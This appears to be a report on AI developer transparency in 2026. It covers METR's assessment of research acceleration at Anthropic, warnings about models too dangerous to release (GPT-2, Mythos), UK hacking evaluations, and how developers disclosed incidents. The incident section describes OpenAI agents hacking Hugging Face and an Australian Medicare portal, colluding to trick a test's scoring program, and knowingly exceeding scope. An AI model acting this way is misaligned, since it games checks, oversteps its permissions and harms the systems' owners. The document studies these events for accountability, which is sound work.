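For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarised the results.

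METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR settled on about double the earlier rate but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

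METR also collected employees' own estimates. Users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast. This may be because some work has to wait for experiments to finish, or because people misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. Charnock and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic survey, which reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, as evidence that companies can publish such summaries. However, readers may easily mistake a figure like this for the overall pace of research.

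Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report as well as the public one. The public version said that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2 and probably too high, but that Anthropic also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close to 2 and how uncertain that guess was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

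The public can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its own findings depended on the redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on METR's word. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

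Salvaggio (2026) is more sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that its report appeared shortly before Anthropic's share listing, when evidence of rapid progress could help attract investors. METR took no payment for the work, though it used free access to Claude. METR's finding that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold was also awkward for the company just before a listing.

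### Does publishing progress speed up the race?

One reason to publish progress on unreleased models is that outsiders otherwise underestimate how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The internal models make the acceleration much harder to dismiss. Even specialists such as Ryan Greenblatt had guessed too low; he had expected AI to speed up AI research and development by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A government that planned around public models would probably prepare too slowly.

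Companies also can't agree on a limit unless they use the same measurement. Microsoft responded to Pachocki's essay by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and reporting a score of 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. The test data is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times, so other companies would also need OpenAI's permission, or a new dataset that everyone can use.

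The opposing fear is that a company that sees a rival pulling ahead will hurry to catch up. Charnock and colleagues have this fear about figures on computing power, but Pachocki's essay could have the same effect. In it, he gives competitors evidence that pretraining is producing large gains again and names the range where he expects the next ones. In Microsoft's response, Suleyman put his model "in the same ballpark" as the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

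None of this proves that any company has sped up because a rival published its progress. Proof would be hard to find, because companies keep their plans secret and were already competing hard. There is better evidence that outsiders underestimate progress, though it comes mainly from one company.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That risk is a good reason to withhold research methods but a much weaker reason to withhold a score, because a rival who sees the score learns how well the model predicts text without learning how to build it.

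Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains Anthropic's perplexity scores. He argues that the scores can't be very sensitive if OpenAI published its own. He may be overstating the point, because OpenAI said that publishing put it at a competitive disadvantage, though it judged that publishing was still worthwhile.

Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait. Mowshowitz, who wants every developer to publish its scores, points out that the company is in a quiet period until 14 December, following its share listing. Investors might also ask why an important figure was missing from the prospectus. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its speed. The report could include the trend in perplexity across Anthropic's models, which would be informative even if nobody can yet compare its scores with OpenAI's.

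## Announcing a model too risky to release, and the charge of marketing by fear

Developers sometimes tell the public that they have built a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Both times, critics accused the company of using fear to advertise its work.

### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short opening into several coherent paragraphs. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use them to write fake news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse.

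OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first, which would give people time to discuss the consequences.

Before publishing the research, OpenAI let a few journalists use the full model. The press ran headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. EFF complained that academics had no such access and so couldn't tell how advanced the model was. OpenAI had published a list of possible misuses but no rigorous risk assessment. It had also compared its decision to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the maker fixes it. EFF thought the comparison was wrong, because nobody can issue a fix for convincing fake news and OpenAI had set no date for publishing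 the rest.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported at the time that many academics in the field were unimpressed. They saw the model as only a larger version of one OpenAI had published months earlier, and suspected the company of withholding it to create hype. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the techniques involved, thought they were missing the point. He had warned about misuse for some time, but people took little notice until OpenAI showed them what such a model could do.

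Howard was undecided about whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. He estimated that rebuilding it would cost about $100,000, which would stop a small organisation but not a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign. Withholding the model would probably give the public a couple of months to prepare, but would leave most defenders without the tool. A defender of OpenAI replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that fake media had never been so easy to make, so researchers had to start considering misuse before releasing models.

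OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with a medium-sized version in May, a larger one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile four research organisations studied the unreleased version. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a model of the same size. Some other developers had copied the staged approach.

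When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no sign that they had done it. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI attributed these discussions to the media attention, so its warning had apparently created a small attention hazard.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be misused by training versions of it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But in a Cornell team's survey, people found the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's, rating them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. The smaller version had already been public since August, apparently without much harm. This suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger of the full model, though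 a few months is a short test and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't see every threat.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after a leak in March had revealed that the model existed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The developers of both programs had already fixed these flaws.

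Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to the model. The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Fortune (2026) reported that about 40 more organisations that maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

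Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic was also in talks with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence, and the UK's AI Security Institute had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, which is as capable as Mythos but automatically passes most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. It reserved Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, for vetted users.

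Anthropic's statements in the weeks before the release are hard to reconcile. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it described its safeguards as robust enough. Outside testers had been attacking them in the weeks before the launch. A company can honestly say that it lacks a safeguard until the tests are finished, but readers on 2 June would not have known that a public release was seven days away.

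The release lasted only three days at first. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government knew of a way round the safeguards, but objected that this method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later restored both models.

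### Restricting an ability instead of a model

By contrast, OpenAI warned the public on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, then began rolling out the model less than four weeks later. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities.

OpenAI had already used this arrangement for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5 for most security work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix worked. OpenAI reserved a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialists authorised to test systems by attacking them, and verified those specialists more strictly.

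By June Anthropic had reached much the same arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The main difference is that Anthropic gave defenders the dangerous version two months before the public got any model of that class, while OpenAI released Astra to both groups within a short period. A head start for defenders is most valuable if a developer doubts that its safeguards will work.

### Four decisions for the developer

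A developer with a dangerous model first has to decide whether to announce it at all. It could tell the affected software makers privately and say nothing to the public until it has a version to sell. That would avoid telling rivals and criminals what is now possible. But a secret shared by 50 organisations probably won't last, and their customers would notice the repairs. One release from Palo Alto Networks during Project Glasswing had more than five times as many fixes as usual. Silence would also leave organisations that can't repair software themselves without a warning, though they could install updates faster if warned. Silence makes more sense for a biological danger that only a few specialists could address, since a public warning would mostly inform attackers.

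Developers should **brief the people who can reduce the harm** before briefing the press. Software makers and government testers had Mythos Preview before the public heard Anthropic's claims, so they could start repairs and check some of those claims. OpenAI briefed journalists first in 2019, and academics then had to argue about a model they couldn't examine.

Choosing the early users fairly is harder. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it looked for those whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, few of which were in the first group. Anthropic also required the new partners to meet its security standards before they got access.

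These criteria are sensible, but a developer that chooses its own early users can also favour companies it does business with. The launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Early users may also keep quiet about a model's faults for fear of losing access. For these reasons, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets a model early. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work like Project Glasswing, but it continued to choose the partners itself in the meantime.

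Finally, the developer has to say **what would end the restriction**. Staged releases have no standard length, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and a leak can end one early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the model's weights 12 days later. A restriction also loses much of its value once rivals offer the same ability without safeguards.

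In April Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", but it set no standard for how well they had to work, so it could decide at any time that they were good enough. Larkfield, the invented developer, could be more exact: "We will release this model when two outside teams have each spent 500 hours attacking its safeguards without finding a general way round them, and when the makers of the ten most widely used programs affected have fixed the serious flaws we reported. We will publish our progress on 1 September even if we have met neither condition." It should also say what would make it withdraw the model, because someone may find a way round the safeguards soon after release.

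### The charge

Sam Altman called Anthropic's restriction of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though as head of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, he had a reason to belittle the model. *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* reports that he then confirmed OpenAI would offer GPT-5.5-Cyber only to "critical cyber defenders". OpenAI may have come to see the same danger, or may have noticed that the marketing worked well.

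Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the AI industry for years and has no rival model to sell, argues in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic follows a routine of "scare, hype, release". Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement before moving to Anthropic. Seven years later, he says, they frightened the public again, enjoyed the press coverage and a jump in Anthropic's valuation, and put the new model on sale two months afterwards with some guardrails added.

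In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport questioned whether there was much to fear. He pointed out that researchers had worried about AI hacking for years. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws that researchers gave it. Anthropic had also reported that its previous model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500 unknown flaws, so this ability was not new either. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress.

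Newport also cited an experiment by the security expert Stanislav Fort, in which eight small, cheap models all found a flaw that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until outsiders verify them.

The charge has a political version too. If lawmakers come to believe that only vetted people should use the strongest models, they may pass rules that large companies can meet and small ones can't. Such rules would especially hurt companies that let anyone download their models, because those companies can't vet their users. Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It also counts *distillation*, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on Claude's answers, among the dangers that Fable 5's safeguards block. Anthropic says the copies might have no safeguards, but blocking distillation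 also protects its business. In 2019, EFF similarly feared that OpenAI's secrecy would encourage an "arms race between corporate giants" in place of open research.

### The reply

Anthropic presumably gave up a lot of revenue by not selling Mythos Preview to everyone in April, though nobody outside the company can calculate how much. The loss was smaller than it looks, because partners who used up their credits had to pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, about five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve the public. Even in June, it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it only when it had enough capacity.

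There is better evidence that defenders used the time. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and thought the model gave fewer false alarms than human testers.

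Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time. They had fixed 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Nine weeks therefore gave rich companies time to repair much of their software but was far too short for everyone else. That would have been a strong objection to releasing Mythos Preview itself in June, but it is a weaker one to releasing Fable 5, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described as blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

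This is also the main weakness in Marcus's slogan. In April Anthropic warned mostly about hacking, and in June it tried to remove that ability from the version it released to the public. His observation that the world had not ended proves little, because only selected organisations could use the model in those two months. His point about the guardrails is stronger, since the public had to take Anthropic's word that they would work. Outside testers found no general way to bypass them before the release, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

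Fort's experiment was also less damaging than Newport suggested. A reader commented under Newport's essay that Fort's company, Aisle, had given the small models the faulty code directly, often with a hint. Mythos Preview had to find the faulty code first. Aisle itself described its results as an upper bound on how well the small models would do if they had to search a whole program.

The state laws of 2025 and 2026 weaken the political charge that Anthropic raised the alarm to win favourable rules, because they put their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million and largely spare small rivals. Anthropic also couldn't control how officials responded to its warning. The order of 12 June shut down Anthropic's best product and left its competitors' models on sale. Anthropic may still have hoped for favourable rules, but the order was a setback for any such plan.

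### What the UK tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports measurements by an organization that wasn't selling the model. The institute has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older systems.

It first used *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It completed just over 85% of the easier "Apprentice" challenges, and UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were in a similar range.

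The difference was larger in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Models can perform similarly on single tasks but very differently on a long attack. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding at each of the 32 steps, and failing any step means failing the whole attack. Its probability of completing the attack is then *p*³².

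| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 90% to 96.3% would look only slightly better in a test of single skills, but it would finish the attack about nine times as often. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, so these figures only illustrate why Newport's comparison of two benchmark scores can mislead. Those two scores also mean that Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6.

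The institute noted that its simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack and less security software than many real networks, and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had got inside, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In this first round, the model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. A newer version later finished both simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

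These findings support a serious warning, but not the most alarming coverage. Newport quotes the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that with such a tool every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system, a claim that goes far beyond what the UK tests showed.

### Was Mythos just on trend?

Marcus has also argued that Mythos scored close to the existing trend on an index of general capability. If so, Anthropic presented ordinary progress as a sudden leap.

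But such an index combines many skills, so a model can be on trend overall and well above trend in hacking. The UK figures suggest this was true of Mythos Preview. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was the start of a new trend or a single jump.

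A model that is on trend can still be dangerous, because steady improvement can eventually reach a dangerous level. Marcus's point is a good reason to reject the claim that Mythos was a sudden leap, and the results for GPT-5.5 show that Anthropic's model was less exceptional than its publicity implied. They also show that another company was close behind, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for hurrying to repair software.

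### How to tell an informative warning from an empty one

A warning like Anthropic's can be both true and profitable because customers pay for the same ability that makes the model dangerous. A bank can use the model to find the same flaws that a thief would look for. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so even an honest warning about the hacking almost inevitably advertises the model as a very good programmer.

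The publicity makes the announcement weaker evidence, because a company might make it whether or not the model was dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is as dangerous as its developer claims. The developer would issue the warning 90% of the time if the claim were true and, for the publicity, 60% of the time if it were false. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. If an outside test would confirm the danger 90% of the time when the claim was true and 10% of the time when it was false, a positive result would raise that estimate further, to 93%. It therefore helps to look for evidence that would be hard to produce if the claim were false.

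One such sign is that the company gives something up. A company with a harmless model has little reason to turn away customers or stop its own work, unless the publicity is worth more than what it loses. Outsiders can rarely measure either amount.

*Outside measurement* is usually more convincing, if the tester can publish unfavorable results without the developer's permission. *Specificity* helps because a precise claim, such as "this model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD," is easier to disprove than a vague one, such as "this model will reshape cybersecurity." *A checkable prediction* needs a date and an outcome that would prove the company wrong.

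| | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the speaker | Low, since OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2 | Nine weeks without public sales, though Anthropic may have lacked the capacity for them | OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new security controls |
| Outside measurement | None at first, then studies by four research partners | UK tests, and results from software makers such as Mozilla | Irregular's tests, with mixed results |
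| Specificity | A list of possible misuses | Repaired flaws in named software, and hashes for some of the others | No scores on 7 August, most of the evidence by 3 September |
| Checkable prediction | Other researchers could rebuild the model, and several did | Many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months | OpenAI left the Critical rating open on 7 August and confirmed it on 1 September |

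The Mythos warning does much better than the GPT-2 one on the middle two tests, which are the easiest for outsiders to check. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI already has such a model, but a single company doesn't fulfil the prediction. If only two or three developers can match Mythos Preview's results in the UK tests by June 2027, Anthropic will have underestimated how much time defenders had.

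## Reporting an incident

A developer can usually choose when to announce a new model. After an incident, though, other people may need information from the developer before it has finished investigating. If an AI system broke into their computers, it may have left those computers open to further intrusion or taken data they must protect.

### From discovery to correction

A developer that finds its system has acted outside its authority has six things to do. Several can happen at the same time.

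1. Establish what happened. The developer stops the system, preserves its logs and works out whose computers it reached and when. It doesn't need to know why the system misbehaved before it warns anyone.
2. Tell those affected. They may have to change passwords or repair a flaw, and they may not have noticed anything. The message should reach someone who can act on it the same day, and its first sentence should state that the developer's own system broke in.
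3. Tell the authorities. The statutory deadlines cover only serious harm, so much of this reporting is voluntary. If the victim is a government, its technical staff and its ministers both need to know.
4. Tell the public, once the victim has had a chance to secure its systems. An early statement can be short if it separates what the developer knows from what it is still checking.
5. Commission an outside account. The developer usually decides what outsiders may see, so they should publish the terms of their work along with the findings.
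6. Correct the record. Early statements often contain mistakes, and readers need to know what changed and when.

### Delays in the 2026 cases

The numbers in brackets are days since the event, or since its last day if it lasted several days. Dates for the Medicare case are Australian.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Developer told those affected | Public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
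| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (7) | 20 July (7) | Attack: 16 July, from Hugging Face (3). OpenAI's role: 21 July, from OpenAI (8) |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (83) | 24 September, from the Prime Minister (97) |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | Unknown | Unknown | September, from Reuters |
| OpenAI, New South Wales government | Around the start of October | Unknown | Within 48 hours, by its own account | By 6 October, from OpenAI |
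| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July, from Anthropic (91 to 120 for the April events) |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August, from Meta |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, from a press report that Google confirmed (93 to 152) |

The Medicare delay between the breach and the warning was 83 days by either the American or the Australian calendar. People often give it as 84 days, counting from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the warning.

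In at least four of the seven cases, someone other than the developer broke the news. The shortest delay before the public heard anything was three days, and in that case the victim disclosed the incident.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

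On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called this his favourite detail.

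OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, one day after making the connection. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said its models had been trying to obtain the answers to a hacking test. It also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came six days after the attack ended, and OpenAI needed the victim's help to understand it.

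A week later OpenAI added a dated update above the original text. The first version had mentioned a "pre-release model", which sounded like an upcoming product. The update explained that this model was a research prototype OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a guide on a personal website, Dubach defends such changes because a dated correction preserves a record of what a company knew at each stage, and writes that "the failure would be changing the claims silently."

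A correction can still leave readers with a false impression. In the same update, OpenAI said that no model planned for release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. A month later, it reported that a different internal model had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product. The statements are consistent, but a customer waiting for Astra would have wanted to know both.

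Hugging Face published its own post-mortem on 29 July, and OpenAI described more of the events at a security conference on 5 August. The 37-page technical report followed on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. It revealed that on 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity during the same kind of test, and the staff on call had advised that they did not need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents reached the internet again. The company conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Axios put the missed signals in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

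The statement of 21 July included none of this. OpenAI may not have known it then, since the report says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the agents' messages to one another mattered. A fast first statement followed by a slower full report served readers better here than either would have alone.

### What the outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page account on the same day. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

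The investigators' findings differed from earlier accounts in two ways. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI had said that the agents wanted the answers. The investigators also had access to the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see, and concluded that the agents had realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical and had joined in anyway. In July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

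According to Greenblatt (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed alarm of 27 June. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs were also out of scope. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not confirm it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the engagement.

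Wijk and colleagues published these terms at the start of their account. They took no payment and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore put a good deal of trust in their account of what the agents did that week, but have only OpenAI's word for how well the company responded.

OpenAI's report also had omissions that no outsider filled. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report left out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and had much less technical evidence than Hugging Face's post-mortem. The exact instructions would help outsiders judge whether the wording had encouraged the agents to go too far. If OpenAI considered the instructions hazardous, it could have explained why and shown them to the investigators.

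### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Staff had asked the agent to research medical spending. OpenAI did not notice the breach until it reviewed past tests, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August.

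The company then waited 29 days. During that time Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and nobody mentioned the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia. Altman may not have known about the breach.

OpenAI's warning arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the aftermath from almost 100 pages of messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

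- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 14 September, after a weekend, they began to test whether the flaw was real.
- On 15 September they confirmed it.
- Nine days after the email, the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach.
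- On 24 September, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.

The email's wording probably contributed to the delay. OpenAI wrote that it was reporting a "security vulnerability" and that one of its models had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. Further down, it listed what the model had read and offered a briefing, but a busy analyst who read only the first lines would take the email for a routine tip from a researcher. A clearer version might have begun: "On 19 June one of our AI agents broke into your Medicare statistics portal and read files that are not public. We have found no sign that it saw patient records. The flaw may still be open, so please call us today." OpenAI should also have telephoned.

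Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach. During those weeks, a criminal could have found and used the same flaw while the people who could fix it did not know about it.

Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and told reporters that Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to Altman. He objected most to the delay. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* reported that he ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. The government also set up a taskforce, and the incident strengthened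 its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

The government had also been slow. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach five days before the public did, and the tabled messages show that staff worried during that time that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. A government may reasonably need a few days after a warning to check that nobody has taken patient records. But the victim and the developer should agree early on a date for the announcement, so that neither has to guess what the other will do.

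On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. "I want to begin with an apology," Kwon said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. "Our response here was not good enough." He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

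A committee member asked why OpenAI had not called ministers at once. Kwon replied that staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That helps explain why OpenAI chose the inbox it did, but is a weaker explanation for the 29-day delay. Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. He said the company had already told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours because it now monitored its models in real time during tests. That is a large improvement, but it is only one case, and the figure comes from OpenAI.

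After the apology, another member asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the September email. Kwon didn't think so but offered to check. Days later, Guardian Australia reported that the company's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the final text. Using AI this way did no harm, and Kwon had properly hedged his answer. But the story reminded readers of an email OpenAI was trying to move past, and the company could have checked how it was written while preparing for the hearing.

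### Does it help to confess first?

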